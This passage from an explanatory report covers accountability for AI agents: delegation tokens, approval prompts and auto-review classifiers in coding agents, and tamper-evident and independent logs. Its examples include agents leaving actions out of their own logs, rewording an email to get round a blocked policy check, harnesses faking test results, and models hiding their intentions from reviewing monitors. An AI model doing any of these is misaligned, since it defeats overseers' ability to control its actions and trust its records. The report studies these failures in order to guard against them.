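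The samples are only illustrations and may not be meant to form a single story. In a real log, though, these entries would suggest that an agent had acted first and obtained permission afterwards, even though the action record alone would have looked fine.

### Where the chain breaks

Claims-agent-7 can easily break the chain by sharing its own token with search-agent-3 instead of obtaining a narrower one for it. The calls are then logged under claims-agent-7, and the sub-agent appears in no record. Dalugoda (2026), in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, accepts that nothing can stop an agent from sharing a credential, and would hold the agent that shared it accountable for everything that followed. Holding software accountable means little, so the agency would have to decide in advance which person answers for claims-agent-7.

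An agent that works for several people can also record an action under the wrong person's authority. In Dalugoda's example, an agent holds one token from Alice and another from Carol, and both allow it to update the same dataset. If it makes an update for Carol but records it under Alice's token, every signature is valid and the update fits Alice's permissions, so the record doesn't reveal the mistake. The software should therefore assign each action to a task before the agent acts.

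The chain is also harder to verify between organisations. If search-agent-3 needs a discharge date from a hospital, it has to get a token from the hospital's authorization server, and the hospital may have to rely on that server's information about which agents were involved earlier. The draft *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) would add a signed receipt for each earlier step so that the hospital could check those steps itself.

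The agency may not want the hospital to see the full chain, which reveals who works on a claim and how the agency organises its agents. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain, at the boundary between the two organisations, with a code that only the agency can look up. This protects staff and claimants, but someone investigating from the hospital's side would need the agency's help to find officer 4417.

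### Four proposals compared

Most of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's version expired on 19 November 2026.

The proposal from Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, has the most support. According to the IETF's status page, a working group had adopted their draft and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims by 9 September 2026. "AIMS" is short for Agent Identity Management System, their name for everything an organisation needs to identify its agents and control their permissions. The proposal mostly combines existing standards. According to the minutes of a June meeting, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), one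 co-author argued that AI is software and that "we are not starting from scratch".

The July version of the draft, the last before the working group's own, sets a minimum for audit logs. As Kasselman and colleagues list them, each event must record:

- the agent
- the person or system it acted for, if any
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and whether the system allowed it
- the time and an identifier that links related events
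- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of access, and its cause

This list is good for reconstructing what an agent did, but it has no place for a person's reasons or the legal power behind the person's permission. An agency would have to link each event to its own decision record to find those.

Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance tokens preserve what the officer asked for. An issuer, such as the agency's own system, signs the request, ideally in the officer's own words, along with the limits the officer stated. Each agent that handles the task adds a summary of what it understood the task to be. A request can change as it is passed along even if nobody exceeds their authority, which Dalugoda compares to sending an intern for a coffee and getting a pound of beans. The summaries could show where the request changed.

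The summaries are only as reliable as whoever writes them. In the current version, the issuer signs every entry and the agents sign nothing, so the signature on an entry about search-agent-3 shows only that the issuer recorded it. Dalugoda recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write the entries whenever it can observe the agent.

In March 2026, Dalugoda wanted agents to verify the token before acting. By October, Dalugoda had banned using the token for any access decision, after a reviewer, Alan Karp, warned that a second access control system beside the first is a known hazard. The ban seems right, because a record that can block work gives people a reason to get around it. The proposal has one author, and its published software did not yet match the October version.

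Both designs assume that the agent's operator, the company that builds and runs it, passes on the user's wishes faithfully. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) addresses this assumption by having the operator show the user its instructions to the agent before the agent starts. The user then signs a receipt that contains the permitted actions, the prohibitions, a time window and a hash of those instructions. A public log stores the receipt. If the operator later changes the instructions, they no longer match the hash.

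Nelson's claim that the log makes any deviation by the operator provable is too strong, because the log holds evidence only of the instructions the user saw. To find a change, an investigator also needs the instructions the agent ran on, which the operator controls. An optional measurement of the running system could narrow this gap if secure hardware produced it. Nelson wrote in May that the protocol "removes" the operator as a trusted third party, but in later versions claims only that it reduces reliance on the operator.

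Nelson also bans ordinary language from the list of permitted actions. This makes the list easier for software to enforce but leaves out what the user was trying to achieve. The receipts and Dalugoda's tokens would therefore work better together than alone.

Signed payment mandates cover a narrower task. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations. A shopper signs a mandate for an exact basket and price, or signs one that sets conditions for the purchase if the agent will buy in the shopper's absence. An exact price is easy to check against the bank statement, but a mandate for "running shoes under 120" lets the agent choose the shoes, and the signature does not show that the shopper would have liked them.

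*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking each approval to a hash of the exact payment, including the payer, the recipient and the amount. The hash would have exposed the change made by the clerk in the previous section, who altered 48,000 to 84,000 after the manager's approval. The paper describes an architecture but reports no results from using it. Its authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment systems.

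| Proposal | Who signs what | What remains unproved | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, the working group's draft | The authorization server signs a token naming the person and the agent | What the person asked for | Adopted by an IETF working group, but not yet a standard. Many services already use the OAuth parts |
| Human Delegation Provenance | The issuer signs the request and each agent's summary | That the summaries are true and none are missing | One author's draft, version of 6 October 2026, with software |
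| Delegation receipts | The user signs permissions, prohibitions and a hash of the operator's instructions | That the agent ran on those instructions | One author's draft, version of 13 June 2026, with software and a hosted service |
| AP2 payment mandates | The shopper signs a basket or a set of conditions | That an open-ended purchase was what the shopper wanted | Industry protocol with many named partners, which does not show how many shoppers use it |

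The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it asked for comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, as the basis for a possible project.

An agency choosing today should start with ordinary OAuth delegation, which its services can probably support soonest, and store the officer's instruction with the token's identifier. Within a single organisation, this would provide much of what Dalugoda's tokens offer. The new formats become more valuable when the agency and the agent's operator don't trust each other's logs.

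### When the person leaves and the agent keeps running

Suppose that on 1 June officer 4417 tells an agent to remind claimants every morning about missing documents. The officer leaves the agency on 31 August. On 1 September the agent sends the reminders as usual.

Short-lived credentials may not prevent this. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that an agent's credentials expire quickly and renew automatically, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. A credential that lasts an hour would renew 8,760 times in a year. Each renewal might show that the software had passed its security checks, but not that anybody still wanted the reminders. The instruction needs its own expiry date, which only a person can extend.

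The proposals treat expiry differently. A delegation receipt has a time window, and the agent must check that the receipt is valid before it acts. A Human Delegation Provenance token also has an end date, but it does not prevent the agent from acting after that date. An auditor would only report that some of the agent's entries came after the authorised period, so the agency would still need another way to stop the reminders.

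The agency could also revoke the agent's access when it closes the officer's account. The draft from Kasselman and colleagues describes signals for this, and a service that receives one must stop accepting the old permission without undue delay. But subscribing to the signals is optional, and a service that doesn't subscribe might keep accepting a token until it expires.

Stopping every agent on its owner's last day is safe but disruptive. Staff who have seen the reminders stop once may set up the next agent under its own identity, which OAuth allows. That agent would keep running no matter who left, but its token wouldn't identify a person. The agency would then need a register that links the agent to a responsible person, like an investment firm's list of trading algorithms.

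In the register that Blackburn and colleagues propose, an entry identifies the agent's organisation, its permitted tools and a "responsible party or role". A separate record shows who gave the agent its authority, for what purpose, with what limits and for how long. Nobody can change that record, but the system checks the current state of the authority each time the agent uses it. Separating the record from the current state is sensible because it remains true that officer 4417 gave the instruction on 1 June after the permission has ended.

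Choosing whether a person or a role should own an AI agent resembles a choice in public law. The delegation in *Pintarich* was to an office, so it did not depend on who held that office. Similarly, if the agent's owner is "manager, late claims team", somebody is still responsible for it after a manager resigns. But a new manager may own an agent for months without knowing that it exists.

The register should therefore record both the role and the person who currently holds it, and ask each new holder to accept the agent. For the reminders, it might look like this:

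| Date in 2026 | What happens | Person responsible | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Officer 4417 gives the instruction, which expires on 30 November. The manager accepts responsibility | Officer 3050, manager | Send reminders |
| 31 August | Officer 4417 leaves | Officer 3050, manager | Send reminders |
| 5 October | A new manager starts and has 14 days to accept the agent | Officer 6112, not yet accepted | Send reminders |
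| 19 October | The new manager has not replied | Officer 6112, not yet accepted | Write drafts only |
| 22 October | The new manager reads 20 recent reminders and renews the instruction until 31 January | Officer 6112, manager | Send reminders |

Switching to drafts does less damage than stopping the agent, because claimants get their reminders a few days late instead of not at all. An agent that pays claimants would need a different fallback, such as having an officer approve each payment.

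The renewal on 22 October is a discretionary decision and should have a decision record. A manager who inherits 60 agents could renew them all in a minute, so the record should include which reminders the manager read and why the agency still needs the agent.

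## Checking that an approval governs what the agent does

An agent may have permission to do something and still have to ask a person first. Suppose claims-agent-7 has finished the letter that officer 4417 wanted, and the officer is asked in an on-screen window whether to send it. The officer's click on "yes" or "no" is a confirmation, but it doesn't itself control whether the letter is sent. If the agent already holds a token that lets it send letters, it could send this one whatever the officer clicks. A reader therefore has to check that what happened to the letter matches what the officer clicked.

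### What the person sees and what the log keeps

Coding agents are a well-documented example, because their makers publish detailed manuals. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs many harmless commands without asking. In its manual mode, it stops before changing files or running most other commands. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that wants to test a program. The prompt shows a short description, the exact command ("npm test") and four choices:

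- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for "npm test" followed by anything
- yes, and switch to auto mode
- no

The user can attach a comment to a plain yes or no, which is the closest thing to a field for recording reasons. The options that save a rule don't accept comments, so users can't explain their longest-lasting choices. "Don't ask again" for a command applies to every future session in the same project until someone removes the rule, whereas approval to edit files ends with the session.

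Organisations can have Claude Code export a log of these decisions. In ordinary interactive sessions, it uses the following labels, according to Anthropic.

| What happened | Label in the log |
|---|---|
| The user said yes once | user_temporary |
| The user allowed file edits for the rest of the session | user_temporary |
| The user chose "don't ask again" | user_permanent |
| A later command matched that saved rule | config |
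| Company policy allowed the command | config |
| The user said no | user_reject |

An auditor who finds "config" in a command's log entry can't tell from that entry whether a user had earlier said "always" or the company set a policy. The log also omits the command unless the organisation turns on an extra setting, so by default the auditor can see that a user approved a shell command at 14:05, but not whether it ran tests or deleted a database. More usefully, each decision has an identifier that links it to the result of the action.

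OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its access to the network. It normally asks for approval only when it needs to cross those limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's log export is off by default.

There is often less public information about other agents. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 papers and documents about agents. Thirty-seven clearly showed monitoring, but only six made clear where the system stops for a check. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so a representative sample might look worse. However, some agents may have controls that nobody has described publicly.

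### How often people say yes

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. About half of active command-line users have added rules that allow some commands in advance, and many of these rules cover any Python or Node.js program, which in practice allows almost anything.

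As with override rates, the 97% figure alone can't show whether users are careless. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

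The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for a product with fewer prompts. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and most still approved the command.

### When a second model approves

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. It is meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked.

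Codex has a similar feature called auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

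The reviewing model therefore approved 99% of requests, an even higher share than Claude Code's users approved. It refused about 90% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewing model cannot reliably catch a model that hides its intentions, because the request may look harmless.

The record should name the reviewing model and its version as the approver. Naming the user would be false for the 713 actions that no user saw. In March 2026, gabec-openai's *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (2026) made this distinction in Codex by labelling these approvals "automated_reviewer". Anthropic documents no label for the classifier in Claude Code, so its approvals presumably appear as "config".

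The record also needs to identify the policy the model applied and the person or organisation that turned on automatic review, much as an investment firm links each trading algorithm to the person who authorised it.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent's permissions stay the same, but a model now answers requests that used to go to the user. In effect, the user has delegated the power to approve requests, and they can delegate only the powers they were free to pass on. Officer 4417 could reasonably let a model decide whether the agent may open a file. But, like a token, the setting cannot pass on the officer's legal power to accept late claims. The model would also be judging whether a command is safe for the computer, which does not establish whether the claimant has good cause.

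Some sessions use automatic review even though the user never turned it on. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Claude Code logs changes of mode, but a session that starts in auto mode has no change to log. The record should include the starting mode and whether the user, the organisation or the software's maker chose it, because a default that the user never looked at is weak evidence that the user delegated anything.

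Codex also lets users approve an action that the model refused, but the approval covers only that exact action and only one retry. The model sees the approval but can refuse again. A good record would keep both the user's approval and the model's second decision, because "approved by user" alone would be misleading if the action never ran.

### Two tests for an approval

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether people's decisions controlled what agents did. They used two tests:

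- **Refusal safety:** after a person refuses an action, it must not take effect, even if the system later reverses it.
- **Bounded authorization completeness:** the system must finish every approved action within a set number of steps, provided that the action is still possible, the approval still stands and its conditions still hold.

For the second test, they keep track of unfinished work:

pending actions = actions authorised by the latest decision − actions confirmed complete

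A run passes if no eligible action is still pending at the end.

Both tests are necessary. In 100 of their cases, a program that did nothing avoided every refused action but completed no approved ones. A program that did everything completed all 100 approved cases but carried out all 100 refused ones. An auditor who checked only for refused actions would give the program that did nothing a perfect score.

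Deng and colleagues ran their tests on copies of business systems and checked the resulting data, such as whether an order was cancelled, without relying on the agent's account. They looked at three places where a decision could get lost: the AI model, the framework (the software that runs the model's actions and pauses for approval), and the workflow that connects the approval to the action.

| What they tested | Approved but not completed | Refused but carried out |
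|---|---|---|
| Three models, 100 retail cases each | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| CrewAI framework, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Google ADK framework, two approvals in one reply | One of the two, in all three tasks with each model | None reported |
| Public n8n workflows | None, because they compared only workflows that worked after "Approve" | 4 of 59 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100 of its approved cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97 and GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96. In most of the seven failures, the agent asked again about something the customer had already approved. One agent confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order. Another told the customer about a price difference on an exchange and asked for approval again, which seems right if the customer had not known the price.

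In a larger set of 3,300 approved runs, the models left 68 unfinished. Restating the exact action in the approval raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on the same tasks, but it did not clearly help Claude Haiku 5.5.

When a task with several branches paused for approval, CrewAI saved the approval and the business data. But it did not reschedule the approved step after the pause, so the step never ran. A repaired copy completed all 672 approved actions. Exactly eight of every 16 approved runs per task failed, so the 50% failure rate probably reflects the mix of conditions in the test. It does not mean that CrewAI's users lose half their approvals.

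**Google ADK.** The agent asked to cancel two orders, and the person approved both in a single reply. ADK carried out only one cancellation. When the person sent the same two approvals separately, ADK carried out both cancellations. An auditor who read only the approvals would see in either case that the person had approved both.

People use n8n to connect apps into automatic workflows. Three of the four faulty workflows asked for approval but never checked the answer. After "Reject", one sent a reply to a customer, another queued a video for production and the third published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path, but that path set the item's status to "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed it. All four would pass an audit that checked only for an approval step.

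These results show how approvals fail, but not how often they fail in practice. Deng and colleagues built the approval points themselves and chose retail cases where they expected trouble. They selected 100 n8n workflows from an archive of 5,606, looking for approval paths they could interpret, and could compare only 59. The Google ADK result comes from three tasks, and the 672 approved CrewAI runs repeat just 42. The framework results apply to particular software versions, and the developers may have fixed the failures since.

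### Approvals that are out of date

A valid approval can stop being valid before the agent acts on it. Suppose an account holds 10,000, and its owner approves a transfer of 5,000 provided that at least 4,000 remains. Before the agent makes the transfer, another authorised payment takes 3,000. The transfer would now leave only 2,000, so the agent should not make it.

Deng and colleagues tested this kind of case on the Agno framework, using simulated banking tools. A person approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve remained, and then another payment used up the money. The transfer still went through in all four test runs with each of the three models. The record of the approval was accurate, but nobody checked the condition again before the money moved.

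In another test, the person withdrew an approved transfer and approved a different one in the message that restarted the agent. Agno made the old transfer before the agent had read the message, again in all four runs with each model. In some runs, the new transfer never happened. The framework was acting on a stored approval, which the person's message had not changed. A withdrawal therefore has to reach the component that carries out the action, not just the agent.

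### What an approval record needs

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify what Alice approved. In the paper's design, only a separate component holds the credential for an irreversible action, such as publishing an article. Just before acting, this component compares the pending action with the stored approval. It blocks the action if the approved item has changed, if the approval was made under a different version of the policy, or if the workflow skipped the required approval.

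Suppose officer 4417 approves the letter at 14:05 on 3 June, provided that the claimant has not already sent the missing discharge letter. The claimant uploads the discharge letter at 14:40, and the agency's mail system tries to send the approved letter at 15:00.

| Field | Entry | Problem it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Officer 4417, for this action only | An old rule that looks like a new decision |
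| Exact action and arguments | Post draft 3 to the claimant's address, with a hash of both | A different letter or address |
| Condition | No discharge letter on file at the time of sending | A transfer after the reserve has gone |
| Version | Decision 2, replacing the approval of draft 2 | An approval that the officer has withdrawn |
| Expiry | 3 June, 17:00 | A letter that goes out weeks later |
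| Observed effect | 15:00: condition failed. The mail system shows no letter sent | Approved work that disappears |

The last entry should come from the mail system, which the agent does not control. The agency also needs a daily list of approved actions with no observed effect. The component that Bindschaedler and colleagues propose would block an unapproved letter, but it could not detect that a framework had lost an approved one, because it would receive no request to send that letter.

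The design works only if the agent cannot reach the credential some other way. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that many coding agents can reach the user's own credentials. They tested the design on past data and 999 artificial workflow plans, so its performance in a working organisation is unknown. Even if the agent did exactly what was approved, approving the letter could still have been a mistake.

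### Approving one action or a batch

If claims-agent-7 has 40 reminder letters to send, officer 4417 could approve each one separately or approve the whole batch.

Approving each action separately gives the clearest record, because every action has its own answer. This suits payments, which differ in amount and recipient and can be hard to recover. It also limits the damage from a careless click to one payment. But an officer who has to answer dozens of prompts may stop reading them.

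With a batch, the officer can look at the 40 names together, read the template and a few finished letters, and remove anyone who should not get one. Some evidence suggests that people engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single actions, though some of those rejections probably reflect only a preference for a different approach. Fewer prompts would not fully solve the problem either, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

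The cases in a batch also need to be alike in the way that matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing some human reviews with rules. For code changes, reusing earlier decisions and letting documentation changes through would have avoided 8.5% of reviews, and about 1% of the skipped reviews would have had a different outcome. For translations, they tried a rule that let through short, apparently low-risk passages. People had edited roughly 63% of the additional passages this rule would have approved. Many of these passages read badly even though they had passed automatic checks.

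The software has to track every item in a batch separately. Some of Deng and colleagues' retail cases mixed approved and refused actions, and GPT-6.1-Sol completed the approved part in only eight of ten such cases. The Google ADK fault would be even easier to miss in a batch of 40 letters, because sending 39 could look like success.

For the reminders, the officer should approve a fixed text and a fixed list of 40 claimants, and the approval should expire at 17:00. Before sending each letter, the system should check whether the claimant has already replied and record the result. If someone adds a forty-first name after that, the letter to that person needs a new approval. Choosing "Always allow reminders" would save the officer a click tomorrow, but that approval would have no list, limit or end date.

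Letters that threaten to stop a benefit should get separate approval, because a mistake could do real harm before anyone corrected it. Shi and DiFranzo likewise want people to focus their attention before serious changes that are hard to reverse. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of review for agents at financial firms, with a person reviewing irreversible actions. Anthropic recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems, even with auto mode on.

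## Testing whether the log is complete and trustworthy

The mail system's log can settle whether the agency sent a reminder letter, but only if the log is sound. A log loses integrity if someone changes an entry later, and it is incomplete if an event is never recorded. Software protects well against changed entries but hardly at all against missing ones, and the two problems are easy to confuse. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make about their agents.

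### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

A hash chain links a log's entries with hashes, the short codes that also link delegation tokens. Each code depends on the entry and on the code before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ is its code and H is the hash function. Suppose claims-agent-7 logs letters to claimants 512, 377 and 860. A function simple enough to check by hand multiplies the previous code by seven, adds the claimant's number and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous code is zero.

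| Entry | Letter to claimant | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0 × 7 + 512 = 512 | 512 |
| 2 | 377 | 512 × 7 + 377 = 3,961 | 961 |
| 3 | 860 | 961 × 7 + 860 = 7,587 | 587 |

If someone later changes 377 to 378, the second code should be 962, so the stored 961 reveals the change. If they also change that code to 962, the third code will be wrong, because it should then be 594.

This function is far too weak for real use, because changing 377 to 378 and 860 to 853 gives 587 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code.

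Even with a strong function, someone who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recalculate every later code so that the new chain is consistent. A digital signature stops intruders from doing this, because only the holder of a secret key can sign the new codes. The key's holder, who is often the party under investigation, can still rewrite the log.

A checkpoint lets an outsider detect that a log has been rewritten. For example, at noon an agency sends the code of its latest log entry, 587, to another party, such as its outside auditor. If that entry's code is later 594, the auditor knows that someone rewrote the log. The checkpoint protects only the entries made before noon, so an agency that sends one a week has up to a week to rewrite new entries undetected.

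The next table assumes that the auditor received the checkpoint after the third entry.

| What happens to the log | Chain alone | Chain with signed codes | Chain with outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes entry 2 but not the codes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An intruder changes entry 2 and recalculates the codes | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The key's holder does the same and signs again | Missed | Missed | Detected |
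| Someone deletes entry 3 and its code | Missed | Missed, if code 961 has its own signature | Detected |
| The agent sends a letter and never logs it | Missed | Missed | Missed |

None of the three methods detects the problem in the last row, where the agent also wrote to claimant 204 but made no entry. The codes are still 512, 961 and 587, the signatures are valid and the auditor's copy matches, because the methods protect only what is in the log.

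*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the integrity of logs on a scale with four levels, which are no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale helps buyers compare products, but a log with the top grade can still be incomplete. The scale also has no grade for a checkpoint that someone else holds.

Completeness also depends on what counts as an event. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A complete log of sent emails would omit the blocked attempt, so a reader couldn't see that the agent may have been working around the policy.

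A missing field can be as harmful as a missing entry. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are. Zhao points out, for example, that the AIMS draft's minimum list for audit logs leaves out details such as an email's recipient.

Some of the missing facts may date from months before the action, so Cobbe and colleagues want records of the whole process. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording approvals and waivers for the model itself in the same tamper-evident trail as the technical events.

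### "A person approves every external email"

Whether a log is complete enough depends on what someone wants to prove with it. Zhao gives the example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them, and which states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao constructed the records for teaching and did not run an agent, so the example illustrates a method and is not evidence of how real agents behave.

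Nobody can check the firm's statement until it specifies what counts as approval and which emails it covers. Zhao's method is to settle both points before anyone looks at the records.

| Element | Restated claim |
|---|---|
| Policy | P-7, version 3. Each email with an attachment to an outside address must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email |
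| Period and scope | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | Agent log, by the agent. Grant log, by the authorization server. Delivery log, by the mail gateway that every external email must pass through |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish one violation. Supported if they show that they captured every email in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise undecidable |

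The restated claim is much narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, although an agent can disclose a secret in the body of a message. It also lets a person approve several documents for one recipient together. If the firm passes the test, it should publish the restated claim instead of the original.

### Five states of the evidence

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but it contains no emails, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

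In State B, the auditor has all three logs for an email called tx-19. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 on 4 March that the user "alvarez" had approved a grant for this recipient and attachment. The agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway delivered it a second after that. The gateway independently calculated the attachment's hash, which matched. This email complied with P-7, but the claim covers the whole month, so the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way before calling the claim supported.

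**State C.** On 6 March the agent sent tx-23, an email with an attachment, to press@example.net, and the gateway delivered it. The agent's log contains a confirmation that "alvarez" gave in the chat window. The authorization server holds no grant for the email, and its log is complete for the period in which it could have issued one, so the server's records contradict the March claim.

The only evidence of Alvarez's approval comes from the agent's own software, which is under audit. Alvarez may well have clicked "yes" in its chat window, but the confirmation entry records a user and a time without showing which recipient or attachment the user saw. The grant that P-7 requires comes from the authorization server and identifies both. The AIMS draft makes the same distinction, stating that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

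The verdict depends on how P-7 defines approval. An ordinary reader of the firm's statement might think that a click in a chat window is exactly what the firm promised, and nothing in the case shows that alvarez did not want the email sent. Even a grant would not show that alvarez had read the attachment. The auditor has established only that the firm broke its own rule, so the firm needs to settle the rule first.

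In **State D**, the agent's log for tx-31 lists no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved to new storage. Nobody may have approved the email, or the approval may have been lost with the log. The auditor therefore has to call the email undecidable rather than a violation, and report the lost log as a separate failure.

**State E.** The agent's log has a valid hash chain and valid signatures. It lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. No grant matches the email, but nobody can tell whether the agent sent it, so this case is also undecidable. The gateway could have settled this by recording which program had connected to it.

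Because tx-23 is in the file, the overall verdict is "contradicted", whatever turns up about the other emails. Without it, the verdict would be "undecidable", so the firm would still not get "supported".

### Why support needs an independent record

An independent record is written by a party or component that the recorded person or agent does not control. Zhao argues that a log can never support a claim of this kind without an independent record beside it.

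Suppose the agent's log lists emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only these emails, or it may also have sent *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases. An auditor who answers "supported" is wrong in the second case, and one who answers "contradicted" is wrong in the first, so the only safe answer is "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because leaving out *c* doesn't change the other entries or their signatures.

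A gateway log distinguishes the two histories because it contains *c* in only one of them. The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the agent's own software recorded that a person approved the action, the records could be the same even if nobody had.

Refuting the claim takes much less evidence, because one email without a grant is enough. The auditor still needs a complete grant log, because the violation is a grant missing from that log. This is the difference between tx-23 and tx-31.

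The proofs assume that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. They also assume that the independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, that the audited team cannot alter those records, and that an approval under a signed-in account came from the account's owner.

Staff who share passwords break the last of these assumptions. The other writers are also only partly independent, because the gateway and the authorization server belong to other teams at the same firm. An executive with power over all of them could arrange for three matching false records, much as WorldCom's finance chief could give orders to everyone who kept the books. A gateway can prove the log is complete only if nothing can bypass it. If the agent can open a webmail site in a browser, it can send an email that the gateway never handles.

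The decision rule is also stricter than most auditing. It gives the same verdict whether one email in 10,000 was unapproved or 5,000 were, and Zhao leaves out the sampling and materiality thresholds that professional auditors use. "Contradicted" is the right verdict on a claim about every email, but a customer would also want to know how many were unapproved.

The invented benefits agency should check its logs in both directions, confirming that every logged letter was sent and every sent letter was logged. If claims-agent-7 logged 40 letters and the mail system sent 41, somebody has to find the extra one. Matching totals are not enough, because one unlogged letter and one logged letter that never went out would cancel each other out. So the two systems need a shared identifier for each letter. The agency can test the comparison by deleting an entry from a copy of one log and seeing whether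 anyone notices.

### An outside log for coding agents

Experiments with a harness, the software that runs a coding agent, provide better evidence on the same point. A harness passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the only record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave one harness a hash chain, then made it leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a false sentence in another 14. The hash chain flagged none of these 28 faults, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

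A record can mislead even if no one has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects them and records neither the calls nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each record looked complete. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues checked, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

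Careful reading was a poor substitute for a second log. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether the records had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

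Gemini caught the most changes, but largely because it treated everything as suspect. The changes were deliberately subtle, so clumsier ones might be easier to spot.

The outside log records every message between harness and model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program looks for events that appear in only one of the two records. For the fairest test, Dai and colleagues fixed the program's rules before making 84 new runs. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records.

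A harness can defeat part of this by giving the model false results as well. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues had a program change failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so the false results entered the log of messages too. The log of processes still revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test failed, because it had stored the test program's own failure code. It does not store the details of the output, so it could not have revealed changes to those.

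The operator could also rewrite the outside log, but the company that provides the model keeps its own copy of the messages. For the 84 runs, all 708 copies matched the log exactly. The runs were coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, and an agent that works for a week across many services would be harder to watch.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A buyer who is told that logs are "tamper-proof" should therefore ask, as Zhao suggests, which record the agent does not write.

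### What the EU AI Act requires

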